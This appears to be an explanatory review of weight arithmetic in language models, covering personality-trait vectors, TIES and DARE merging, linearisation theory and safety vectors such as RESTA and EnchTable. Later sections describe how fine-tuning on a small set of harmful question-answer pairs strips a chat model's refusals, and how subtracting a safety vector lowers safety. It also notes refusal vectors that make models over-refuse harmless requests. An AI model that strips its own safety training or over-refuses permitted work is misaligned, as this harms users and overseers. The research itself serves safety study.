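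A model can also score strongly on a personality questionnaire but converse unnaturally. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) had pairs of chatbots with assigned personalities talk for ten turns, then asked people which of the two showed more of a given trait. The raters were right 78.5% of the time when activation steering had set the personalities, and 73.3% of the time when prompts had. But they rated the steered dialogues 20 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 74 for the prompted ones. With a third method, which generates a low-rank weight update for each personality, the raters were right 69.9% of the time and rated naturalness at 66. The study did not test personality vectors, and AlpacaEval doesn't measure this kind of naturalness, so it is still unclear how much a strong personality vector reduces naturalness in conversation.

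### Combining five traits

Sun and colleagues next tried to set all five traits at once, each either high or low, which gives 32 possible profiles. For each profile, they added the five matching vectors at a common strength λ. Instruction following got worse when the five coefficients added up to more than 2, so they kept λ between 0.1 and 0.4. The average correlation between λ and the questionnaire scores was 0.58, well below the 0.9 for single vectors. Some of this drop may come from the narrower range of λ, because random variation in the scores matters more when the trait moves less.

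The ten vectors also had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another, which suggests that they share a good deal of content besides the traits. Sun and colleagues tried two published methods, TIES and DARE, to limit interference when adding the vectors.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, start from two ways in which adding or averaging task vectors can lose information. A weight that matters to one model may have changed by a small, unimportant amount in the others, which dilutes the important change. Two models may also have changed the same weight in opposite directions. TIES deals with these problems in three steps:

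1. Trim each vector by keeping its largest entries, for example the top 20% by absolute size, and setting the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding the trimmed entries and taking the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros and entries with the opposite sign.

The method then multiplies the merged vector by λ and adds the result to the original weights. The table shows an example with three vectors and three weights, where trimming keeps two entries per vector.

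| Vector | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Plain average | 0.23 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| A, trimmed | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| B, trimmed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C, trimmed | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − |
| TIES result | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Plain averaging almost cancels the changes to the third weight. TIES keeps a clear change there, but only by discarding B's largest entry. If B were the vector for extraversion, the merged model could lose much of that trait.

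DARE, short for "drop and rescale", works on one vector at a time. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiply the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p). An entry τ becomes 0 with probability p and τ/(1 − p) otherwise, so its expected value is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × τ/(1 − p) = τ

The expected output of each linear layer therefore stays the same for a given input. A single entry can change a lot (at p = 0.9, its standard deviation is three times its original size), but each output adds up thousands of entries, so many of the errors cancel. Yu and colleagues found that they could drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance. Without rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% clearly hurt the models. The method also requires the weight changes from training to be small. It worked when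 fine-tuning had moved weights by about 0.002 or less, and failed after continued pre-training, which can move them by around 0.03.

The next table gives the average correlations for the five-trait merges. Sun and colleagues used a drop rate of 0.5 for DARE.

| Method | Questionnaire, Llama | Questionnaire, Qwen | Word categories, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Addition with DARE | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
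| TIES | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| NPTI | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Prompting | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Prompting with only five adjectives per trait, and modifiers such as "a bit" or "very", gave much better control on the questionnaire. The comparison somewhat favours prompting, because a prompt can specify a trait at full strength, whereas λ = 0.4 adds less than half of the weight change from each fine-tune. Still, the limit on λ is a drawback of adding five vectors, and a developer who only wants a particular personality has little reason to prefer them to a prompt.

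TIES made no difference on Llama and made results worse on Qwen. DARE helped on both, though unevenly. On Llama, it raised the correlation for neuroticism from 0.42 to 0.56 but left openness at 0.55. The researchers attribute the improvement to reduced interference between overlapping vectors. DARE's formula gives little support for this explanation, because the expected sum of the thinned vectors equals the plain sum, including the overlap. The researchers also chose the drop rate by comparing correlations on five-trait merges, so part of the gain may come from tuning an extra setting.

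Evidence from ordinary skills doesn't clearly favour the more elaborate methods either. In the original experiments, TIES beat plain addition by 3.6 points on T5-Large and by 1.5 points on the largest image model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) compared six merging methods on four Llama and Qwen models, using twelve public fine-tunes of each. Only plain addition reliably improved on the original models, generally by less than 1%, while TIES performed about as well as they did. However, the study used λ = 0.1 for TIES and λ = 1 for plain addition. TIES also averages the vectors instead of summing them, so its edits were bound to be small.

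Even a single vector may change more than one trait. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) found in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* that activation steering gave nearly linear control of each Big Five trait, but that the traits shifted together in a pattern unlike the one psychologists expect in people. The correlations for single weight vectors cover only the trait each vector targets, so they would not reveal such side effects.

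### Why subtraction did not reverse the traits

A reliable way to reverse a trait would let developers correct a model without collecting examples of the opposite behaviour. Sun and colleagues tested reversal by subtracting each vector from the original model at full strength (λ = −1). Their scores support their claim that subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait's score, but not their claim that subtracting a low-trait vector raised it.

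| Trait | Original model | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted | Gap between the two | Average fall from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

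All ten edited models scored below the original. Subtracting the low-openness vector, for example, should have raised openness but lowered it from 4.24 to 3.44. The vectors do contain a trait signal, however. For every trait, subtracting the low vector gave a higher score than subtracting the high vector, by 0.89 points on average.

Both subtractions also lower the score, by an average of 1.0 point. In the notation of the previous section, the two edits add −s − b and −s + b to the weights, where s is the shared part and b the trait part. If the effects of these parts on the score add up, the trait part moves it by half the gap between the two edits, or about 0.45 points, and removing the shared part lowers it by more than twice as much. The overlap between the vectors makes this plausible. If a high and a low vector have equal length and a cosine of at least 0.3, the shared part makes up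 at least 65% of each vector's squared length, far more than in the preference-trained vectors of Liang and colleagues.

After subtraction, the models answered interview questions with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which may explain why removing the shared part lowers every score, even for neuroticism. GPT-4o rated each trait from 1 (not present at all) to 5, and such a reply contains little evidence of any trait. All ten fine-tunes taught the model to talk like a person with feelings and habits, so subtracting any of them removes some of this. Sun and colleagues conclude, mainly from the disclaimers, that subtraction may also reduce a model's general ability to converse naturally.

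This makes one-sided tests of subtraction easy to misread. The neuroticism score of 1.30 may largely reflect the model's tendency not to speak as a person, rather than a calmer personality. The problem is visible in the result for the low vector, where the trait part and the shared part push the score in opposite directions. Tests that measure only the fall in an unwanted trait, as the earlier experiments did with malice and sycophancy, can't separate the two effects.

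The contrastive method should help here, since subtracting the difference between the high and low vectors would cancel the part they share. Sun and colleagues had high and low fine-tunes for every trait but tested only the one-sided vectors. Adding the vector from the opposite fine-tune also works. Adding the low-agreeableness vector gave a score of 1.33, compared with 2.60 from subtracting the high-agreeableness vector.

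Activation steering gives similar results. In *PERSONA* (2026), subtracting the vector for "solitary" from the vector for "outgoing" raised extraversion more than the "outgoing" vector did alone. Subtracting the vector for "compassionate" instead kept extraversion high and reduced agreeableness. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such subtraction works for opposed traits but has little effect for closely aligned ones.

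### Transfer to other models

Sun and colleagues also added the personality vectors to other models derived from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These were role-playing models of characters such as Beethoven and Voldemort, a Korean model, a Chinese model and a model that accepts images. If τ_domain is the task vector for the other model's own training and τ_trait is a personality vector, the edit for the Korean model was

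θ_new = θ + 0.6τ_domain + 1.4τ_trait

with DARE applied. The role-playing and image models used the same strengths, with TIES replacing DARE for the image model. The role-playing Beethoven scored 2.4 for extraversion before the edit and 3.9 after adding the high-extraversion vector. Asked about being shy, he had first described an isolated childhood, but after the edit he denied being shy and boasted of his genius. The researchers report similar results for the other combinations of character and trait that they tried.

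The personality vectors came from English dialogues, so the Korean and Chinese models test whether the traits depend on English wording.

| Trait | Korean, low vector | Korean, before | Korean, high vector | Chinese, low vector | Chinese, before | Chinese, high vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.10 | 4.46 | 4.60 | 3.20 | 3.32 | 4.90 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.38 | 4.00 | 3.38 | 2.11 | 3.20 | 4.67 |
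| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.15 | 4.44 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Agreeableness | 2.56 | 3.89 | 4.33 | 2.22 | 3.11 | 4.22 |
| Neuroticism | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3.13 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 4.00 |

Eighteen of the twenty edits moved the score in the intended direction. The exceptions were the high-conscientiousness vector in Korean, which lowered the score from 4.00 to 3.38, and the low-neuroticism vector in Chinese, which raised it from 1.43 to 2.00. Weakening a model's own training to 0.6 of its strength could also shift its scores, so the gap between the high and low versions is a cleaner measure of the vectors' effect. That gap averages 1.3 points in Korean and 2.0 in Chinese, compared with 2.8 between the original English fine-tunes. The traits therefore carried over to other languages, but less strongly, even at the higher strength of 1.4 used in Korean.

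The researchers tested the image model with pictures that Flickr users with known personality scores had liked. The high-trait and low-trait versions of the model described how each picture made them feel, and ten people judged which description was more favourable. The models tended to describe pictures more favourably when people with the matching personality had liked them. However, a very positive model may describe almost any picture favourably, which could explain part of the result for traits such as extraversion.

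Across all these models, the same vector changed a trait in settings that its training data did not cover, so it must contain more than a set of English phrases. But like the training, the tests had the model describe itself or its feelings. They don't show whether a model with a high conscientiousness score would, for example, check its work more carefully.

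## Why does adding weight differences work, and when does it fail?

The simplest explanation of weight arithmetic is that a network responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights. This accounts for the finding that raising λ, the multiplier on a trait's vector, reliably strengthened a personality trait. But it also predicts that subtracting the vector should produce the opposite trait, which did not happen.

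### The linear approximation

Let f(x; θ) be one of the model's outputs for the input x, such as the score it gives to a possible next word. If the change λτ is small,

f(x; θ + λτ) ≈ f(x; θ) + λ ∇f · τ

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of τ and summing the products gives the effect of the whole vector. If the approximation were exact, doubling λ would double the change in the output, reversing the sign of λ would reverse the change, and adding two vectors would change the output by the sum of their separate changes.

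The approximation fails for larger edits because a network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and the output abx. Suppose both weights start at 1, fine-tuning raises both to 1.5, and the input x is 1. The task vector is (0.5, 0.5) and the gradient is (1, 1), so the linear prediction is 1 + λ. The true output is (1 + 0.5λ)², or 1 + λ + 0.25λ².

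| λ | Linear prediction | True output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 |
| −4 | −3 | 1 |

The second-order term, 0.25λ², is positive whether one adds or subtracts the vector. Subtraction therefore lowers the output only up to a point, and at λ = −4 the output returns to its original value. This term grows with the square of the edit's total length, so λ alone doesn't show whether an edit is small.

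Sums fail in a similar way. In the example, the vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) each raise the output from 1 to 1.5. The linear prediction for both together is 2, but the true output is 2.25, because each vector changes the effect of the other.

Sun and colleagues' personality scores show the same kind of asymmetry. For all five traits, adding the low-trait vector and subtracting it both lowered the score, although subtracting the extraversion vector lowered it by only 0.05 points. If the response were linear, adding and subtracting a vector would move the score in opposite directions. However, the scores are ratings of whole replies, so some of the non-linearity may come from the rating scale or from the disclaimers that the edited models produced.

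### Weight disentanglement

Linearity is also not enough to make an edit useful. The three-weight model in the first section was exactly linear, yet subtracting its rudeness vector spoiled the answer to an unrelated question. A useful vector has to change the outputs on its own task's inputs and leave the others alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement. For tasks with vectors τ₁, τ₂, … and non-overlapping sets of inputs D₁, D₂, …, it requires that

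f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) if x belongs to Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the sets

where θ₀ stands for the pre-trained weights and each α is a scaling coefficient. On a photograph of a car, for example, a merged model should behave as if it contained only the vector for recognising cars. The output may still depend on αₜ in a non-linear way.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured interference between task vectors by counting how often a model with two vectors added made a different prediction from a model with only the vector for the task being tested. For CLIP, the image model from the 2022 experiments, such differences were rare near the pre-trained weights and became more common when both vectors' coefficients exceeded 1.

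Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. Randomly initialised networks fine-tuned separately on the eight image tasks reached an average accuracy of 48.5%. Adding all their vectors to the starting network gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. According to *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025), it is still unclear which aspects of pre-training are responsible.

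### Why right angles are a poor guide

Under the linear approximation, adding τ_B does not change the model's outputs on task A's inputs if τ_B is orthogonal (at right angles) to the gradient on those inputs, so that ∇f · τ_B = 0. Many merging methods are instead designed to make task vectors orthogonal to each other, which is a different condition.

Orthogonality between task vectors is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent interference, as a linear model whose gradient with respect to its weights equals its input shows. Suppose task A's input is (1, 1), and the two vectors are τ_A = (1, 0) and τ_B = (0, 1). The vectors are orthogonal, but adding τ_B still changes the output on A's input by 1. If the inputs are instead (1, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0) for B, the vectors τ_A = (1, 0, 1) and τ_B = (0, 1, 1) have a cosine of 0.5 but don't interfere, because each task's input is zero wherever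 the other task's vector is nonzero.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier derivation in which orthogonality is enough to remove the loss from merging. The example shows that any such result also needs an assumption connecting the vectors to the gradients. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) supply one, arguing that the gradient on a task's typical inputs points roughly along that task's own vector. They also prove, under linearisation, that a model is disentangled if different tasks rely on separate internal features. In their account, this separation also makes the corresponding parts of the model's weight matrices orthogonal, so orthogonality is a sign of disentanglement rather than its direct cause.

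Measurements also suggest that the angle between task vectors predicts little about how well they combine. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, added one CLIP task vector to a model fine-tuned on another task. The cosine between the two vectors had a correlation of only 0.12 with the resulting loss of accuracy, compared with 0.75 for a gradient-based forecast. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, reached a similar conclusion for adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. However, their merged models answered only about 0.5% and 1.2% of the test questions correctly, so differences between methods would be hard to detect.

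### The tangent-space experiments of 2023

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether the linear approximation fully explains task arithmetic by applying ordinary task vectors to a linearised CLIP, a method they call post-hoc linearisation. If it did, the vectors would work as well in the linearised model as in the original network. They also tried tangent-space fine-tuning, which trains the linearised model itself, so that its outputs are exactly linear in the weights throughout. In the table, higher numbers are better for addition and lower numbers are better for negation.

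| Method | Addition, small CLIP | Addition, large CLIP | Negation, small CLIP | Negation, large CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 48.4% | 64.4% | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary task arithmetic | 71.4% | 85.1% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Post-hoc linearisation | 57.1% | 75.2% | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 76.5% | 88.5% | 10.9% | 7.9% |

Post-hoc linearisation made addition much worse, so the non-linear part of the network's response helps addition work. Linearisation improved negation, with accuracy on the control task, ImageNet, less than one percentage point lower than with ordinary negation. In a linear model, subtracting a weight difference changes the output by the same amount as adding it, but in the opposite direction, so the kind of reversal seen in the two-weight example can't occur.

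Tangent-space fine-tuning did best on both tests, but Liu and colleagues note that it can double memory use and make training two to three times slower. Hidekel and Raviv found that, on six tasks, separate models reached 87.5% accuracy with linearised fine-tuning and 93.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that linearity does not remove all interference. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that ordinary fine-tuning of language models is not always close to linear, and uses regularisation, an extra penalty during training, to bring it closer.

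A looser kind of linearity may explain why addition works without these changes. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) mixed the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point. At each layer they examined, the mixed model's activations were close to the two fine-tuned models' activations mixed in the same proportions. Adding two task vectors at half strength produces one such mixture, since θ₀ + 0.5τ₁ + 0.5τ₂ is the average of the two fine-tuned models' weights.

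### When addition and negation provably work

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved conditions for a small non-linear network, a transformer with a single layer. In their set-up, each task is a yes-or-no classification that depends on one pattern in the input. The correlation c between the patterns of two tasks is positive for aligned tasks, negative for contradictory tasks and zero for irrelevant ones. The edited model is

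θ = θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂

and the goal is either to perform both tasks or to keep the first and remove the second.

- Addition works for irrelevant and aligned tasks if λ is at least slightly more than 1 − c. The more the tasks overlap, the less of the second vector the model needs. No value of λ works for contradictory tasks.
- Removal works for irrelevant tasks if λ is zero or negative, and for contradictory tasks if λ is negative but not too large. For aligned tasks it works only when the overlap is small.

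The error on the first task can grow with the size of λ, so a very strong edit can hurt performance on that task even when the tasks are irrelevant to each other.

Li and colleagues tested these results by training an image model to tell odd digits from even ones. They coloured the digits so that colour correlated with the answer in the same way in both tasks, in opposite ways, or in only one. The table shows accuracy on the first and second tasks at the best λ for each goal.

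| Relation between tasks | λ to keep both | Accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 | λ to remove task 2 | Accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.4 | 91.8%, 88.4% | −0.6 | 95.0%, 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.6%, 92.5% | 0 | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.5%, 62.5% | −1.0 | 94.2%, 5.0% |

An accuracy of 5% on a yes-or-no task is far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model answers the contradictory task backwards rather than forgetting it, presumably because it follows the colour rule from the first task. Removal also worked at λ = 0, where the second vector is absent, so much of the effect doesn't depend on subtraction.

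Another test supports the idea behind contrastive vectors. The target task was aligned with one available task and contradicted another. Adding only the aligned task's vector gave 88.1% accuracy. Adding that vector at a strength of 1.2 and subtracting the contradictory task's vector at 0.6 gave 91.7%, close to the 92.2% from fine-tuning directly on the target task.

The theory also predicts that removing one behaviour will damage similar ones. Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, on two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter novel. A measure of how closely the model reproduced each text fell by 37% for that novel, almost as much (35%) for its sequel, and by 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

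### Training vectors to interfere less

Some methods change the fine-tuning so that the resulting vectors combine better. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, directly penalise the effect of a new vector on other tasks. In a linearised model, adding τ_B at strength α changes the output for input x by αJ(x)τ_B, where J(x) holds the gradients of all the outputs. Averaging the squared size of this change over task A's inputs gives

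α² τ_Bᵀ G_A τ_B

where G_A is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x). Whoever trains B needs only the matrix G_A and not task A's data. For a model with a million weights, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, so the method approximates it with two small matrices per layer. Porrello and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for both addition and negation.

Liu and colleagues instead add a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update to be orthogonal and have length 1. On the small CLIP model, this raised accuracy after addition from 70.3% to 73.4%. After negation, accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 18.6%, compared with 25.1% without the penalty, and accuracy on ImageNet was almost unchanged. The penalty also controls the length of the vectors, so these gains are not clear evidence that orthogonality itself helps.

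The paper also reports that merged models kept 94% of the separate models' accuracy with the penalty, up from 78% without it. Much of this increase appears to come from a drop in the separate models' accuracy. Dividing the merged accuracy by the share kept suggests that the separate models averaged about 91% accuracy without the penalty and 78% with it.

*Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) proposes the simpler option of fine-tuning only the attention modules, which move information between positions in the input. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this improved addition on both the small and the large CLIP model. It improved negation on the small model but worsened it on the large one, where accuracy on the unwanted task after negation was 24.9%, compared with 18.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

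### Forecasting a merge from the receiving model

The 2023 experiments used gradients calculated at the pre-trained weights, but people often add a vector to a model that has already been trained further. In the two-weight example, adding (0, 0.5) changes the output by 0.5a. The change is 0.5 for the original model, where a is 1, and 0.75 for a model in which training has raised a to 1.5. If training had changed a to −1, the same vector would lower the output.

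Hidekel and Raviv measured how much this matters in real networks. They took a CLIP model fine-tuned on task A, added 0.2 times the vector for task B, and recorded how the outputs on A's images changed. They then used cosine similarity to compare this change with two linear forecasts, one using gradients from the model fine-tuned on A and the other using gradients from the pre-trained model. A cosine of 1 means that the forecast and the actual change have the same direction.

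| Model | Gradient at the receiving model | Gradient at the pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP | 0.949 | 0.122 |
| Large CLIP | 0.924 | 0.090 |
| RoBERTa-base (text) | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-410M (text) | 0.92 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B (text) | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.54 |

The network therefore responds almost linearly to a small edit, but fine-tuning changes what the response is. In the cases Hidekel and Raviv tracked, the direction of the response turned by more than 45 degrees within about the first 20 training steps and settled by step 50, when the weights had moved only a fifth of their final distance. The distance moved does not explain the change, since moving the receiving model equally far in a random direction and calculating the gradient there still gave a cosine of 0.945.

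The forecast works only for small edits. For a full merge of six tasks by plain addition, the cosine fell to 0.72 and the predicted accuracy was wrong by 11 percentage points on average. Using gradients from two points on the path to the merged model raised the cosine to 0.98 and cut the error to 3 points. Hidekel and Raviv also used local gradients to choose merging coefficients, which improved one six-task merge by 3.1 points. Using gradients from the pre-trained model instead made the merge 3.8 points worse.

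The language results come from small pilots. The forecast could rank how much the model's predictions on fixed text would worsen, but it could not identify which freely written replies would get worse. This limitation matters for behavioural traits because they are usually scored on such replies.

### What carries over to behavioural traits

A trait such as sycophancy has no separate set of inputs, because a model can flatter a user in almost any conversation. If two traits can each appear on every input, weight disentanglement requires that adding the second trait's vector leave every output unchanged, which is impossible for a vector that affects a trait.

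A more suitable definition would compare scores for different behaviours on the same inputs. If m_A is the average score for trait A over a set of conversations, the vector for trait B leaves A alone when

m_A(θ + ατ_A + βτ_B) ≈ m_A(θ + ατ_A)

The same test applies to abilities if m_A is accuracy on school mathematics problems. Perin and colleagues' malice vector fails this test, because adding it made Llama worse at such problems. In principle, Porrello and colleagues' penalty could protect such an ability during training if the matrix G came from mathematics problems instead of another task. Protecting a trait that appears in the same conversations as the target would be harder, because penalising every change in the output would also suppress the intended change.

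In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured interference on shared inputs, using vectors for safety, code, mathematics and general instructions. For each prompt, they predicted the merged model's next-word scores by adding the separate effects of two vectors. They then divided the gap between the predicted and actual scores by the total change in scores from the original model to the merged one. A ratio of 0% means the effects add perfectly.

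On code prompts, the ratio for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.5% when the code vector was combined with the mathematics vector, 8.5% with the safety vector, and at most 0.5% with a random vector. It was 9.3% for two vectors from separate training runs on the same task. Similar vectors therefore interacted most in this test, which suggests that related traits may be especially hard to combine by addition. However, adding two similar vectors also produces a longer edit, which makes second-order effects larger.

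Interference also depended on the prompt's content and format. The safety vector interfered with the code vector more than the mathematics vector did, by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but by only 0.1 on mathematics prompts. On a public set of code prompts, this difference was 6.9 points without a template, 0.3 in the instruction template used to train the adapters, and 12.5 in a chat template not used in training.

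Zhu and colleagues warn that tests in the training format can hide interference. According to a companion study they cite, the ratio of interaction to total change can drop in that format because the total change is larger, even if the interaction is no smaller. The measure covers only the next word, and two tests of working code found no clear difference between the merges. Even so, a sycophancy or safety edit that combines well in its training format may combine less well in another, so developers need to test it in the formats users will encounter.

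## What happens when a safety vector is added or subtracted?

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task often makes it more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. A safety vector is meant to repair such a model without another round of training. It is the difference between the weights of an aligned model, which refuses most harmful requests, and those of an unaligned version:

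δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

Adding this vector to a model should make it safer, and subtracting it should make it less safe.

### Choosing the unaligned model

The pre-trained model has had no safety training, but it also hasn't been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation as an assistant. Using it as θ_unaligned therefore gives a difference between the two models that mixes safety with helpfulness.

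Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, instead made an unaligned copy of the aligned model by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The copy keeps most of the aligned model's abilities, so the difference between the two models should consist mainly of safety. *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum* (2024) uses the same formula, but its unaligned model is the model from before preference training, so its vector can contain anything that this training taught.

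Removing a model's safety behaviour is easy. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability that a reply opened with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models.

A safety vector made this way is the harmful fine-tune's task vector with its sign reversed, so adding it to a model is a case of negation. Like other one-sided vectors, it encodes the topics and style of its training examples.

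### The first demonstration

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their method RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". They assume that fine-tuning adds a useful task vector but also removes some amount c of the safety vector:

θ_ft = θ_aligned + τ_task − cδ_safe

Adding the safety vector at strength λ then gives

θ_new = θ_aligned + τ_task + (λ − c)δ_safe

If fine-tuning removed 0.6 of the vector, then λ = 0.6 repairs the damage exactly and λ = 1 overshoots by 0.4. This holds only if ordinary fine-tuning damages safety in the same direction as deliberate harmful training, which experiments have to test.

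The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on five datasets. Three contained general instructions, in English, Chinese and Hindi, and the other two contained programming tasks and mathematics problems. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning on each dataset, then added the safety vector at λ = 0.5 to all ten resulting models. GPT-4 judged which replies to harmful questions were unsafe. The table gives the average share of unsafe replies across the five datasets.

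| Benchmark | Original model | LoRA fine-tunes | LoRA, vector added | Full fine-tunes | Full, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

Adding the safety vector reversed most of the damage on every benchmark. The 100 questions used to build the vector came from CatQA, so the other three benchmarks are a fairer test. Using DARE to drop entries from the fine-tuned models' task vectors before adding the safety vector changed the results only slightly.

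The effect also carried over to other languages, but less completely. On a Vietnamese version of CatQA, the share of unsafe responses from the full fine-tunes fell from 45.5% to 24.1%, compared with 10.2% for the original model. On a Chinese version, it fell from 55.1% to 37.8% for the LoRA fine-tunes, compared with 15.3% for the original.

Scores on the five target tasks fell only slightly, by an average of 2.4% of their value for the LoRA fine-tunes and 0.5% for the full fine-tunes. The largest drop was in programming, where the LoRA model's success rate fell from 15.9% to 14.6%. These results show that the models didn't refuse everything, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. This is a significant gap because, at high strengths, the contrastive refusal vectors of Kasliwal and colleagues made a model refuse many harmless requests.

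### Matching the strength to the model

A single strength λ is unlikely to suit every fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes safety by different amounts. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it with their source models. The fine-tunes tended to be riskier, but in many categories of misbehaviour the changes varied by more than their average size.

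Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, adapt the vector to each model. They first train the unaligned copy in the tangent space, the linearised form of fine-tuning that worked best for Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. They then rescale the resulting vector to a tenth of the length of the receiving model's task vector:

α = 0.1 × ‖τ_task‖ / ‖δ_safe‖

Finally, they weaken the edit in layers where it may interfere with the task. For each layer i, they calculate a score sᵢ for how much the main directions of the safety and task updates overlap, and multiply the safety update by e^(−sᵢ). A score of 0 leaves the update unchanged, and a score of 1 reduces it to 37% of its strength.

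The table compares EnchTable with RESTA on six fine-tuned models. It shows the share of unsafe replies on CatQA and the average accuracy on each model's own task. The EnchTable results are for the version that edits only the attention modules.

| Fine-tuned model | Unsafe, no edit | Unsafe, RESTA | Unsafe, EnchTable | Accuracy, no edit | Accuracy, RESTA | Accuracy, EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
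| Llama 3, programming | 92.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 62.4% | 11.5% | 1.3% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3, medicine | 11.8% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3, programming (LoRA) | 28.7% | 28.2% | 4.9% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5, programming | 32.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 68.3% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| Mistral, programming | 84.9% | 84.8% | 29.6% | 40.6% | 40.6% | 43.6% |

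RESTA made the medical model less safe and less accurate. The share of unsafe responses also rose on two of the three other safety benchmarks. On the Mistral model and the LoRA fine-tune, RESTA changed neither safety nor accuracy. This suggests that the vector was too short to have an effect, so these two failures are only weak evidence that its direction was wrong.

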